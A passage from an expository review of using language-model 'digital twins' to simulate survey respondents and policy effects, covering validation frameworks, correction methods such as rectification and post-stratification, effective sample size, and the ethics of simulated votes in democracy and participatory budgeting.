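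A very detailed profile does not guarantee equal errors either. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the full profiles of participants from the Columbia mega-study. The model predicted their choices in two randomised experiments, on organ donation and green energy, that compared asking people to opt in with asking them to opt out. The twins' estimates of the effects, −28 and −20 percentage points, were both substantially biased.

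### Treating the model's answer as a surrogate

Medical researchers often measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure, because the outcome they care about, such as a heart attack, takes years to appear. Persson and colleagues, who work at Spotify, apply the same idea to language models. They treat a model's answer, Y*, as a surrogate for the human one and ask when it can recover a human effect. Perfect imitation would be enough, but they show that two weaker conditions also suffice:

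- **Surrogacy**: once a researcher knows a person's traits and the model's answer, knowing which version the person saw adds nothing to the prediction of the person's real answer.
- **Comparability**: the relationship between model answers and human answers is the same in the new experiment as in the data from which the researcher learned it.

The researcher first uses an experiment on people to learn μ(L, Y*), the average human answer for people with traits L when the model answers Y*. The human effect is then

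E[μ(L, Y*) | A = 1] − E[μ(L, Y*) | A = 0].

Because μ translates the model's answers into human ones, it can correct answers that are far too high or on the wrong scale. But it cannot supply information that the model never had. Suppose a campaign films the same script twice, once with a local sheriff and once with an unknown actor, and viewers react differently to the two films. A model that reads only the script will give the same answers for both, and surrogacy fails because μ cannot translate identical answers into different reactions.

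Persson and colleagues tried the method on headline tests that the website Upworthy ran on its readers between 2013 and 2015. In 417 tests, one headline was a question and the other was not. They used GPT-4o-mini to predict the share of readers who would click each headline, and averaged ten predictions per headline because random variation in single answers pulls the estimated effect towards zero.

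| Source of the estimate | Effect of a question, in percentage points | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real readers | −0.116 | 100% |
| Model, uncorrected | −0.045 | 39% |
| Model, linear correction | −0.056 | 48% |
| Model, boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Model, random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The uncorrected model got the direction of the effect right but estimated less than half of its size, the opposite of the overestimation in the survey experiments. The last two rows use flexible machine-learning methods, and Persson and colleagues conclude that these close the gap. The remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance, but the best estimate is still about a third too small.

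Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* also describes this case as close to ideal, because the treatments were short texts, the outcome was a click and thousands of earlier tests were available for learning the correction. No such archive exists for a new pension rule. Researchers can rule out surrogacy if it fails a check on past treatments, but passing that check does not show that it holds for an untried treatment. A randomised experiment on people is valid by design, whereas one on a model is valid only by assumption. That assumption is least secure for new ideas, where skipping the experiment on people would save the most.

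### Five levels of validation

Laudy (2026), in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, sets out which claims about a twin researchers can check and which they can't. The framework has five levels of tests:

| Level | What the researcher checks |
|---|---|
| 0 | The overall spread of simulated answers matches the real one in each condition |
| 1 | It also matches within groups, such as young women |
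| 2 | Each twin matches its own person's observed answer |
| 3 | The simulated effect matches the effect in a randomised trial or a comparable study |
| 4 | The results survive stress tests, such as a treatment known to have no effect |

Most of the tests of twins described so far belong to the first three levels, and Laudy shows that they guarantee little about an effect. If the simulated share of supporters is within ε points of the real share in each condition, the estimated effect can still be off by 2ε, because the two errors may be in opposite directions. A simulation that is always within 5 points could miss an effect by 10 points. To be sure of even the direction of a 2-point effect, both shares would have to be within 1 point, but THESEUS, Verasight's simulated poll, was off by 6.7 points on average. This is a worst case, and errors often cancel, but only a test at Level 3 can show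 whether they have.

For a policy that does not exist yet, researchers can check a twin's answers only under present conditions. To treat its answers under the new policy as equally accurate, they must assume what Laudy calls transportability across arms. This assumption is reasonable when the two conditions are similar, such as fuel taxes of 10 and 12 cents. It is doubtful when the policy is unlike anything in the model's training text. The size of the extra error is unknown, and a twin that predicts every present answer correctly can still be wrong by any amount about answers under the new policy. Laudy adds that no simulator based on a language model has yet passed the full set of tests for a specific causal question.

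*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) also treats checking a twin against real data as itself a causal problem. As the title suggests, the realistic aim is to find where a twin is wrong, since data can refute its predictions about interventions more easily than confirm them.

### A simulated lockdown

Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, built a twin for policy use that simulates how people in the United Arab Emirates responded to COVID-19 rules. Ten personas, run on Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, received the date and a 0-to-100 index of how strict the rules were, and gave the probability that they would go to work, visit a park and so on. A formula fitted to data from April 2020 to March 2021 converted the average probabilities into predictions of Google's figures for how much visits to six kinds of place had changed since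 before the pandemic. The researchers then tested the twin against a conventional machine-learning model on ten dates from October 2021 onwards. The table gives the typical errors in percentage points.

| Kind of place | Conventional model | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Shops and recreation | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Parks | 28.1 | 18.9 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.3 | 45.7 |
| Transit stations | 38.7 | 52.6 |
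| Homes | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| Average | 32.5 | 25.8 |

Koaik and colleagues report that the twin was on average 20.7% more accurate than the conventional model. But it was worse in three of the six categories, and the overall gain depends entirely on workplaces, where the conventional model failed badly. Without workplaces, the twin's average error is 29.4 points and the conventional model's is 24.9. They also list a simpler model, which predicts that each day will be like the one before, but give no results for it.

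None of this tests the effect of a lockdown. To estimate that effect, the researchers took 15 April 2020, when the rules stood at 90 on the index, and used the twin to predict how many people would have stayed at home under other rules. It predicted 93% under the actual rules, 73% if the index had been 60, and 95% if it had been 100. Sensibly, the predictions rise as the rules get stricter. But 15 April falls within the period used to fit the formula, so even the match under the actual rules is not an independent test of the twin, and nobody knows how many people would have stayed at home at 60 or 100.

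The likely confounder is the outbreak. Governments imposed strict rules when infections were rising, and rising infections also frightened people into staying at home. A model trained on text about 2020 will associate strict rules with empty streets for both reasons. The prompt stated the rules but not the number of infections, so the model's answer for rules at 60 may also have reflected a milder outbreak and less cautious people. If so, part of the 20-point drop is due to fear rather than the rules, just as four of the six points in the earlier example came from imagined Democrats. A minister who relaxed the rules on this evidence while infections were still high could see a smaller change than the twin predicted.

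Koaik and colleagues say that such results establish plausibility, not causal effects. To get closer to a causal effect, researchers would need to find places or times with similar outbreaks but different rules, and test whether the twin reproduces the difference between them.

### One person under two policies

No data can confirm a twin's most tempting output, a list of who would gain and who would lose from a policy. A person who lived through a lockdown in April 2020 did not also live through that month without one. Observing the same person after the rules are relaxed in May doesn't show what April would have been like without a lockdown, because by then the outbreak has changed and the person has spent a month at home. Asking them what they would have done produces another prediction. A randomised trial can show the average outcome under each policy, but with different people in each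 group.

Averages don't show how many people a policy wins over and how many it loses. Suppose a perfect trial finds 50% support for a government under one policy and 52% under another. The second policy may have won over 2 people in a hundred and lost nobody, or it may have won over 50 and lost 48. Any combination in between with a net gain of 2 would also produce the same percentages.

Laudy gives an example with two simulators that produce the same average outcome and spread under each condition, and the same average benefit of 1 point. In the first, people who do well under one condition tend to do well under the other, and 87% of people benefit from the treatment. In the second, people who do well under one condition tend to do badly under the other, and only 61% benefit. Observed outcomes cannot distinguish the two simulators, because researchers observe each person under only one condition.

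A language model will nevertheless produce both answers for every twin, and the link between them depends on how the researcher runs the software. If the two answers come from separate conversations, the random variation in one is unrelated to that in the other, which can make individual effects look more varied than they are. If the model gives both answers in one conversation, it may make them consistent in a way that people are not. A later experiment can test a twin's forecast of the average effect, but not its forecast that a particular voter would switch sides, because once the voter has seen the message, nobody can find out what she would have done without it.

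## Correcting simulated opinion with answers from real people

A pollster who wants to know what people think now, rather than what they would think under another policy, can ask some of them. Their answers can improve a simulated poll in three main ways, each of which removes a different error.

| Method | What the researcher does | Error it can remove | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Adjusts the model until its answers resemble survey answers | Some wrong answers within groups | Anything the training questions don't reveal about a new one |
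| Post-stratification | Weights simulated people so that their mix matches the population | The wrong mix of people | Wrong answers within groups |
| Rectification | Measures the model's average error on a random sample of people and subtracts it | The average error in one result | Errors in other results and in the simulated answers themselves |

Researchers hold more of a simulated person's traits fixed to limit drift in simulated experiments. This method uses no human answers, so it can't show how far the simulation is from real opinion.

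### Training on survey results

Researchers who want a model to reproduce disagreement can train it further on the results of real surveys. One dataset for this is SubPOP, which Suh and colleagues introduced in 2025. It holds 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, with the distribution of answers in each of 22 groups. For each group and question, the software compares the model's probabilities for the options (q) with the real shares (p), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

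KL = Σ pₖ × ln(pₖ / qₖ)

The result is 0 when the two match and positive otherwise, so this training discourages a model from making a divided group unanimous.

How much real answers help depends on whether the model has any for the question it is simulating. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) treats the two cases as separate tasks. In one, a few people have already answered the question, and the model improves on the estimate their answers give. In the other, the model predicts responses to new questions or from new groups, with no fresh data.

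*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) compared training with prompting on three survey questions. In a US health survey, about 8,500 people were asked on two occasions to list what they had eaten in the past 24 hours. In the Pew panel, 691 people were asked to compare their standard of living with their parents' at the same age, and 643 were asked how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of major cases. The researchers prompted GPT-4o mini and three small open models, and trained only the open ones. The table gives the difference between the simulated and real averages as a percentage of the real average.

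| What the model received | Diet | Living standards | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the person | 88% | 48% | 31% |
| Facts and a persona written from past answers | 82% | 50% | 20% |
| Training on earlier rounds of the same survey | 7% | 34% | 63% |
| Training on SubPOP | 181% | 45% | 33% |

Training on earlier rounds worked very well for diet, where those rounds contained the same question, but it barely beat reusing each person's first answer, which was off by 8%. The earlier Pew rounds contained different questions, and training on them reduced the error for living standards but doubled it for the Supreme Court.

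Training on SubPOP helped little with new questions. Krsteski and colleagues included it because its creators had shown that it generalises to surveys and groups outside the training data. But across the three open models and three questions, it gave a lower error than prompting in only three of nine cases. The failure on diet is not very surprising, because food diaries are very different from opinion polls, but the other two questions came from later rounds of the same panel that supplied SubPOP. However, the test scored only the average answer, whereas training on SubPOP fits a model to the whole distribution of answers.

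(The Supreme Court figures need some care. The paper puts the real average at 3.57 on a four-point scale. Random answers average 2.5 and would miss that by 30%, but the paper reports 62% for them.)

A trained model also can't distinguish between people whose profiles are identical. Training cut the typical error in predicting one person's daily energy intake from 1,257 to 815 kilocalories, which is still nearly half the average intake of 1,766. In one group of women who shared an age band, weight band, ethnicity and type of diet, intake ranged from about 500 to 2,500 kilocalories.

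For the same reason, adding more training data soon improves predictions only slightly. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) used a conventional statistical model and facts such as age, income and occupation to predict how Americans rate their own health. The correlation between its predictions and people's real answers was 0.33 after 100 training examples, 0.46 after 1,000 and 0.49 after 5,000.

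### Reweighting simulated people

Pollsters routinely correct the mix of people in a sample. If too few young people respond, each young respondent counts for more. The same procedure, post-stratification, works on simulated people, but it changes only how much each answer counts. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* gives an example in which this makes the result worse:

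| | Real people | Simulation | Simulation, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's share of the population | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Support in group A | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Support in group B | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Overall support | 50% | 52% | 60% |

The simulation overstates support by 10 points in both groups, but it also contains too many people from the less supportive group, which offsets most of that error. Correcting the proportions of the two groups therefore increases the overall error from 2 points to 10.

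The same thing can happen with real simulations, though less neatly. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, 2026) cites work by Gordon and colleagues, who put simulated respondents through the same post-stratification as their human sample. This left the remaining error in the distribution of answers unchanged.

Reweighting works well for correcting the demographic mix of simulated personas. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) used raking, which adjusts the weights until the totals for each trait match official figures, on a set of Korean personas. The largest possible error in any group's share fell from 1.81 to 0.73 percentage points. Some error remained because raking matches region, sex and age separately, so the number of young women in one province, for example, can still be slightly wrong.

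Weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing altogether. Kim compared simulated Koreans with a national survey of media use and found that all the "teenagers" in the persona collection were 19, because it contained nobody younger. The survey's teenagers ranged from 10 to 19, and only 15.5% of them were 19. The simulated rates of using services such as YouTube were off by 7.5 points when compared with real 19-year-olds and by 11.8 points when compared with all the survey's teenagers.

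Reweighting is much more useful when real people supply the answers. Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) first estimates each group's answer with a statistical model, which uses data from similar groups when a group has few respondents. It then weights those estimates by census counts. In Kim's test, MRP with 100 real respondents estimated media use in 14 age-and-sex groups about as accurately as plain group averages would with 384 respondents.

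Simulated respondents seldom improved on that. In a preregistered test, Kim removed all real respondents from one group at a time and compared two ways of using simulated answers against MRP and a simpler statistical method. The simulated answers did better in 10 of 40 comparisons and worse in 22. In a later, exploratory analysis, Kim added the simulated rates to MRP as another predictor. With personas run on Google's Gemini, this cut the error for the missing group by 2.75 points when there were 50 real respondents elsewhere, and by 0.93 points when there were 800. With a second model, the improvement was less than a point. The simulated rates were far off, but they still gave some information about which groups used a service more than others. It is an open question whether this holds for political opinions, which follow age and sex less closely than the use of messaging apps does.

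### Rectification, step by step

Rectification is the only one of the three methods that comes with a guarantee about the final number. Statisticians know its general form as prediction-powered inference. It works like this:

1. The researcher takes a large file describing the population, such as census records, has the model answer as each person in it, and averages the answers.
2. The researcher puts the question to a small random sample of real people.
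3. The model answers as each of those people too, from the same kinds of facts and with the same prompt.
4. The researcher subtracts each twin's answer from the person's own answer and averages the differences.
5. The researcher adds that average to the result of step 1.

Suppose 60% of the twins in the large file favour a policy. Among 500 sampled people, 46% favour it, while 58% of their twins do. The average difference is −12 points, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 12 = 48%.

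Write Y for a person's answer and T for the twin's. The expected value of the estimate is

E[T] + E[Y − T] = E[Y],

which is the true population average. The twins' answers cancel, whatever they are. Twins that all lean 20 points to the left, or that answer at random, still give an estimate that is right on average. Nobody has to know why the model errs, as long as someone has measured by how much.

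The cancellation needs E[T] to be the same in both places, and that rests on three conditions:

- The people are a random sample of the population, or the researcher knows each person's chance of selection and weights the answers accordingly.
- The large file covers the same population and records the same facts in the same way.
- The model has not learned from the sampled people's answers. If it has, its errors for them will be smaller than for everyone else, and the correction will be too small.

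Researchers can partly work around the last condition by training several versions of a model, each on part of the sample, and predicting each person's answer with the version that was not trained on it.

The guarantee covers only the number being corrected. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* points out that rectification can improve an average without changing any simulated record. Someone who then uses those records to study which voters hold a particular pair of opinions is still working with uncorrected data.

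### How many people the twins can replace

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If twins' answers vary as much as people's and correlate with them at only 0.2, subtracting them adds more noise than it removes, and 1,000 real people count as only 625. Researchers therefore multiply the twins' answers by a weight, λ. After rearrangement, the estimate is

Ȳ + λ(T̄_N − T̄_n),

where Ȳ is the average answer of the n sampled people, T̄_n is the average of their twins, and T̄_N is the average of all N twins in the large file. With λ = 0.2, the example above becomes 46 + 0.2 × (60 − 58) = 46.4%.

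In this form, the estimate starts from the human result. The twins are used only to check whether the sample happened to include too few people of the kinds who favour the policy, and the estimate is adjusted slightly to allow for that.

When N is very large, T̄_N hardly varies, and the variance of the estimate is

(σ_Y² − 2λrσ_Yσ_T + λ²σ_T²) / n,

where σ_Y and σ_T are the standard deviations of the human and twin answers and r is the correlation between them. The variance is smallest when λ = rσ_Y/σ_T, which gives

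σ_Y²(1 − r²) / n.

A survey without twins has a variance of σ_Y²/n. With the best weight and unlimited twins, n people are therefore worth n/(1 − r²).

| Correlation between twins and people | What 1,000 people count as |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,042 |
| 0.5 | 1,333 |
| 0.7 | 1,961 |
| 0.9 | 5,263 |

The formula no longer includes model error, which extra personas can't reduce, or the number of twins. A million twins with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 42 interviews. Far fewer than a million are enough to get close to the limit. In an example from the same review, 100 people and 900 further profiles, with a correlation of 0.6, are worth 148 people, and unlimited profiles would raise that only to 156.

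In the Columbia mega-study, the twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.197 with those of the people they modeled, which would make 1,000 respondents as informative as about 1,040. Even that is optimistic for a national poll, because step 1 would require more than 500 earlier answers from everyone in the large file, and census records contain only demographic facts. Twins built from demographic facts, including party and ideology, had a correlation of 0.145, which would make 1,000 respondents as informative as 1,021.

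Wei and Zhu measured the gain in effective sample size on 37 opinion questions from the 2022 General Social Survey and 46 health questions from a 2017 survey. For each, they used more than three million records from the American Community Survey as population data. The table shows the average gain.

| Source of the predictions | Health questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional model trained on earlier surveys | 12.2% | 7.5% |
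| Conventional model trained on the same survey | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

For the 3,544 people in the General Social Survey, a gain of 7.5% is equivalent to about 270 extra interviews, and a gain of 2.8% to about 100. Conventional models produced much larger gains on a few opinion questions, including more than 20% on one about legalising marijuana. Rectification helped less with estimating how opinions relate to traits such as education than with estimating averages.

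A language model has an advantage over a conventional model when a question has no earlier answers to train on. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated at 0.44 with people's answers without any training examples, while the conventional model needed nearly 1,000 to match that. Researchers can test both models' predictions on the human sample before relying on either.

### Rectifying with 100 people

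Krsteski and colleagues applied rectification to their three questions, using 100 human answers per question. The first two columns of figures show the error averaged over the three questions, and the remaining columns show the gain in effective sample size.

| Method | Error before | Error after | Gain, diet | Gain, living standards | Gain, Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the person | 55.6% | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
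| Persona from past answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Trained on the same survey | 34.7% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Trained on SubPOP | 86.2% | 3.5% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

The 100 human answers account for most of the large fall in error. The weight λ averaged 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the Supreme Court estimate was almost entirely the human average. Since a rectified estimate has no systematic bias, the remaining error of 3% to 5% should be mostly sampling error from using only 100 answers. When the researchers repeated the exercise with 100 different random samples, nearly every combination of model and method had an error between 3% and 6%, whether or not the model had been trained.

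The gains are a better measure of what the models added. On the political question, 100 people gave an effective sample size of 101 to 103, which by the formula above implies a correlation below 0.2. Giving the twins full weight (λ = 1) reduced the effective sample size, averaged over the questions, by about a third or more with every method. On a question from the Columbia dataset about how much money people would want for testing a risky vaccine, the gain was under 2%.

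They then asked how to divide 1,000 human answers about diet between training the model and rectifying its results. The error was lowest with 20% for training and 80% for rectification. Using a larger share for training increased both the error and the gain in effective sample size, but that gain never exceeded about 2%. They recommend reserving most answers for rectification and warn that the best split will differ in other settings.

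The case for rectification is probably stronger than this split suggests. The gains were positive even with only 200 people left for rectification, so they must be relative to those 200 and not to the original 1,000. If 800 answers with a 2% gain are worth 816, a pollster would do better to use all 1,000 directly. Moving 200 of them to training would help only if it raised the value of the other 800 by a quarter, which requires a correlation of about 0.45. For a single national figure, it therefore makes sense to train on existing answers and use new ones to measure the error.

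Each group needs its own correction. When the researchers shifted all simulated diets by the same national amount, the error fell in six of the seven groups they reported, but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. Correcting the results for Hispanic men requires a random sample of Hispanic men, and the correction is unstable if that sample is small. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives no universal minimum sample size, because the size needed depends on the response rate, the variability of the answers, the subgroup and other factors.

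### Borrowing from other answers

Human answers can also improve simulated opinion on questions or groups that they do not directly cover. Bang and colleagues put real results from the same survey into the prompt. On 246 questions from weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents without these results, 38 with the results of three other questions, and 50 with the results of half the survey. The increase was largest for questions in a series, such as ratings of several politicians. Recent polls by other firms barely helped.

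The method worked best for groups. When asked about a group directly, the same model was as accurate as a survey of 27 group members. When the prompt included the real result for the whole population, it was as accurate as a survey of 163. Much of the improvement comes from adding the model's estimated difference between the group and the population to the real overall result. If the model puts support at 60% overall and 70% among young women, and the real overall figure is 52%, then 52 + (70 − 60) = 62% is a better estimate for young women, because the model's errors for the group and the population are usually similar. This arithmetic alone raised the equivalent survey size to 116. The pattern held in two later polls that Bang and colleagues had set aside until they had finalized their method.

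They also combine simulated and human results in a weighted average that treats the simulation as r extra respondents. If 50 people answer each question and the model counts as 31 more, the result is equivalent to a survey of 81. For a survey this small, this adds far more than rectification with poor twins would. However, some of the model's bias remains in the estimate. And because the value of r comes from other questions, it doesn't warn a pollster when the model does badly on the question being asked.

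Real answers to the question itself remain much more valuable. A hundred people who answered only the other half of the survey, with their answers to this half simulated, added as much information about a question as 19 people who actually answered it. Bang and colleagues therefore advise asking a few people every question instead of asking many people half the questions and simulating the rest.

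### What no correction can supply

All of these methods need answers from real people. If nobody has been asked about a proposal, researchers can't calculate the average difference between people's answers and their twins' answers. Census data can't replace those answers, because two populations with the same mix of ages, incomes and parties can still disagree about the proposal. Researchers can borrow the correction from a similar question, but then the guarantee no longer holds and the correction may make the estimate worse. For example, correcting GPT-4o's 2020 forecast using its 2016 error would have made the forecast less accurate.

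A correction also goes out of date. Suppose a pollster measures the −12 points above in September, and a scandal then lowers real support from 48% to 42%. If the twins have no information about the scandal, they still give 60%, and the corrected result is still 48%. The pollster needs new answers from real people, collected after the scandal. After a disaster, such answers are hardest to get from the people it affected most. Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, used language models to fill in missing answers in a survey of 946 Florida residents after Hurricane Milton. The average error was near zero because opposite errors in different groups cancelled out, and the models' predictions were systematically too low for people with several disadvantages, such as a low income and a health problem.

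People who never answer surveys are missing from the human sample, and therefore from the corrections based on it. Suppose 80% of adults answer surveys and 50% of them support a policy, while the other 20% never answer and 30% of them support it. True support is 46%. If the two groups look alike in the census file, the rectified estimate will approach 50%, and better twins will only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure. Wei and Zhu state that the method does not correct this bias. MRP has the same weakness. As *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) explains, it assumes that among people with the same listed traits, being in the sample is unrelated to the answer, and no one can test that assumption with the sample alone.

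Official election results can partly correct for survey nonresponse because they count the votes of people who refuse surveys. *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data* (2026) uses the errors of MRP estimates in the 2020 results to correct district estimates for 2024. The remaining errors in 2024 were related to a district's share of Black residents in a way that the 2020 errors were not, so the earlier election could not have revealed the problem. No official count exists for opinions on zoning or refugees, so estimates of those opinions cannot be corrected this way.

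## What policy uses require beyond accuracy

Even if a pollster could correct every error in a simulated poll, a government would still have to decide what it may do on the basis of the result. Predicting what people would say, measuring what they do say, and speaking for them with their authority are different roles. In an election, a bookmaker predicts the result, officials count the votes, and the winner may then act for all the voters, including those who chose somebody else. Officials would still have to count the votes even if the bookmaker always predicted correctly.

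### Is a poll a forecast or a measurement?

Recht asks this about polls in general. Forecasters can predict how many votes a candidate will get without talking to voters, by using the president's approval rating, economic growth and whether the incumbent is standing. Pollsters already adjust their results with such models, and Recht suspects that the models would predict elections well even without the polls. Those forecasts would be useful, but they would not be measurements.

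A measurement needs an object that already exists, and public opinion is so hard to define that even human polls may not fully meet this standard. But a person can give an answer that was not already recorded anywhere, while a digital twin's answer comes from a model and data that existed before the question. The article *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* describes a hypothetical campaign manager who, the morning after a debate, asks a model what undecided voters now think and gets an answer that may be right but that no voter gave.

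In the Pew Research Center's *Q&A* of May 2026, Courtney Kennedy, who runs the centre's work on methods, accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately. She still opposes replacing respondents, because polls let the public tell leaders what hardships they face and what they want done. A minister could learn from an accurate model how many people can't heat their homes. But people who report a cold home in a poll are also demanding that the minister act, and they would lose that way of making the demand if a model replaced them.

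Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a political communication scholar whom Karpas interviewed, worries about a feedback loop. If leaders use AI to estimate public opinion and then repeat those estimates to the public, people may form their views partly in response to opinions nobody held.

### A vote cast without asking

Suppose a digital twin predicts Maria's vote correctly 99 times out of 100, and the company that runs it casts the predicted vote on election day without asking her. Across 100 million voters, such twins would cast about a million wrong votes. These could all fall on one group, because aggregation does not always cancel errors about groups. Even when the twin is right about Maria, casting her vote without asking her is wrong, and higher accuracy would not fix that.

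A person has not consented to a policy just because her digital twin accurately predicts that she would. Similarly, an estate agent may know for certain that an owner would accept an offer, but can't sell the house without the owner's signature.

A voter whose digital twin votes for her also can't change her vote after the data is collected. Twins can be accurate largely because most people vote much as they did before, so a twin is most likely to fail when a voter has reconsidered. If twins vote using data from September, nothing a candidate does in October can change any votes.

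When a digital twin answers for a resident, nobody has given reasons for the answer. A secret ballot doesn't require reasons either, but voters have them, and their neighbours can argue with them about those reasons. In a public consultation, reasons matter more than totals because one resident's argument may change the plan. A model can write a fluent justification on request, but that text doesn't necessarily describe what produced its answer.

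Finally, Maria has nobody to hold to account. Voters can remove a legislator who ignores them. If a twin votes wrongly, the fault may lie with the developer of the model, the company that assembled the profile or the authority that adopted the system. Maria could not discover the mistake unless someone kept a record linking her name to her vote, which a secret ballot is meant to prevent.

Maria could give her consent. Britain already lets some voters appoint someone to vote for them, and she could appoint her twin on the condition that she can overrule it. Serious proposals for political twins are closer to this arrangement than to the thought experiment.

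### The case for augmented democracy

In 2018, César Hidalgo proposed augmented democracy, in which citizens would have personal software agents to help them take part in many more decisions. The idea responds to a weakness of elections, where each party offers a bundle of policies and a voter who likes its tax plan but not its school plan has to accept or reject both. Voting on every policy separately would solve this, but few people have time to study hundreds of proposals. An agent that knew a citizen's views could do much of that work.

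Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested whether language models could predict people's views on policy proposals. They used data from Brazucracia, a website where volunteers repeatedly chose between two proposals taken from candidates' programmes during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The site had 67 proposals and recorded 8,719 choices by 267 people. Each person made about 33 choices on average, out of 2,211 possible pairs.

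The researchers trained six models, all now outdated, on the choices and demographic traits of half the participants, and had them predict the choices of the other half. Llama-2 7B was right 77% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 70%, where guessing would score 50%. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose proposals by Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and people on the right always choose those by Jair Bolsonaro. They were also right 65% to 77% of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, a case where the bundle rule can't predict the choice. This supports the advocates' central claim that a party label leaves out much of what a citizen wants.

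The models also helped to estimate what the whole group wanted. A proposal's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it won:

Wᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ / Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ)

where wᵢⱼ is the number of times that people chose proposal i over proposal j. The researchers compared win rates from a small sample with those from all 267 people, using R², which is 100% when the two sets rise and fall together exactly. A random 5% sample, about 13 people, scored roughly 30%. Adding simulated choices for some of the others raised this to about 75%. With a quarter of the participants, the improvement was 7 to 10 points, and above about 30% of participants the advantage disappeared.

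These totals describe 267 volunteers rather than Brazil's population. The improvement depended little on which demographic facts the models received, which suggests that they had mainly learned which proposals were popular with everyone. That helps estimate totals but does little to justify using a twin to represent a particular person. Unlike rectification, the method does not measure the error that the simulated choices introduce.

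All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than other people, even after the researchers had balanced the training data. If twins voted, this would give some citizens more influence than others. Suppose twins vote as their owners would 80% of the time for graduates and 70% for everyone else. Each wrong vote goes to the other side, so 100 graduates on the same side would get a net 60 votes, while 100 non-graduates would get 40.

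More data might improve the twins, but people differ in how much they write and publish. Gudiño and colleagues note that remote communities without internet access may contribute nothing. Some models also gave different answers when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals, and consistency was below 70% in some cases. The researchers say that nobody yet understands well why a model prefers one proposal to another, and conclude that language models are not ready for a full system of augmented democracy.

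Voters have shown little enthusiasm for a related idea, the AI politician. In Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, a candidate promising government by AI won 4,013 votes for mayor in 2018 and 516 in 2022. Advocates of augmented democracy reply that they want each citizen to control their own agent, rather than have one AI govern everybody.

### Voting rules that tolerate wrong votes

Some advocates argue that simulated votes can be individually wrong and still lead to a fair result if the counting rule is good. *Generative AI Voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) tested this with participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how a city should spend a fixed sum. The usual "greedy" rule funds the most popular project, then the next most popular that the city can still afford, and so on. Under the method of equal shares, each voter controls an equal share of the budget, and the city funds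 a project only if its supporters' shares can cover its cost.

Suppose 100 residents share a budget of 100,000 francs, or 1,000 each. Sixty support both a playground and a skate park, which cost 45,000 each, and the other forty support a library extension that costs 30,000. The greedy rule funds the playground and the skate park, which leaves too little for the library. With equal shares, the 60 residents pay 750 each for the playground and can't then afford the skate park. The other 40 pay 750 each for the library.

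Now suppose that twins vote for all of them, and that 12 playground supporters have twins that vote for the library instead.

| | Votes for playground and skate park | Votes for library | Greedy rule funds | Equal shares funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real votes | 60 | 40 | Playground, skate park | Playground, library |
| Simulated votes | 48 | 52 | Library, playground | Playground, library |

Ties go to the playground. The errors change the greedy result but not the equal-shares result. But if 12 library supporters instead had twins that voted for the playground and skate park, equal shares would no longer fund the library, and the greedy result would stay the same. Whether equal shares tolerates errors better in practice therefore depends on which errors the models make.

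Majumdar and colleagues simulated voters with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, using data from the US elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020 and from a 2023 vote in the Swiss city of Aarau, which chose its winning projects by equal shares. They measured how closely human and simulated preferences between pairs of options matched. For individuals, the match averaged 82.3% in the US elections, which had two options, but only 5.2% in the real Aarau vote and 27.2% in a survey held before it. Winning projects matched much better, averaging 68.8% under equal shares and a similar proportional rule. This was 30.7% higher than under the greedy rule, and still 21.4% higher when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners, so the advantage did not come only from funding more projects.

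The researchers also removed voters who seemed likely to abstain and replaced some of them with simulated ones. Under the equal shares voting rule, simulating people with low political engagement recovered up to 50% more of the match lost through these removals than simulating randomly chosen absentees. The journal version, *Generative AI voting* (2026), covers 363 elections and calls proportional rules a "win-win", with fairer outcomes for people and fairer representation by AI.

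This is good evidence that the choice of voting rule affects how much harm simulation errors do, but weaker evidence for using language models to represent people who don't vote. The "abstainers" had actually voted, which is how the researchers knew what they wanted. Real abstainers may want something else, or may be abstaining on purpose. A conventional machine-learning model also did slightly better than the language models. A city that adopted the method in Aarau would be counting ballots that bore little resemblance to those of the people named on them. Even if the resulting list of projects was reasonable, those people might not have authorised the votes behind it.

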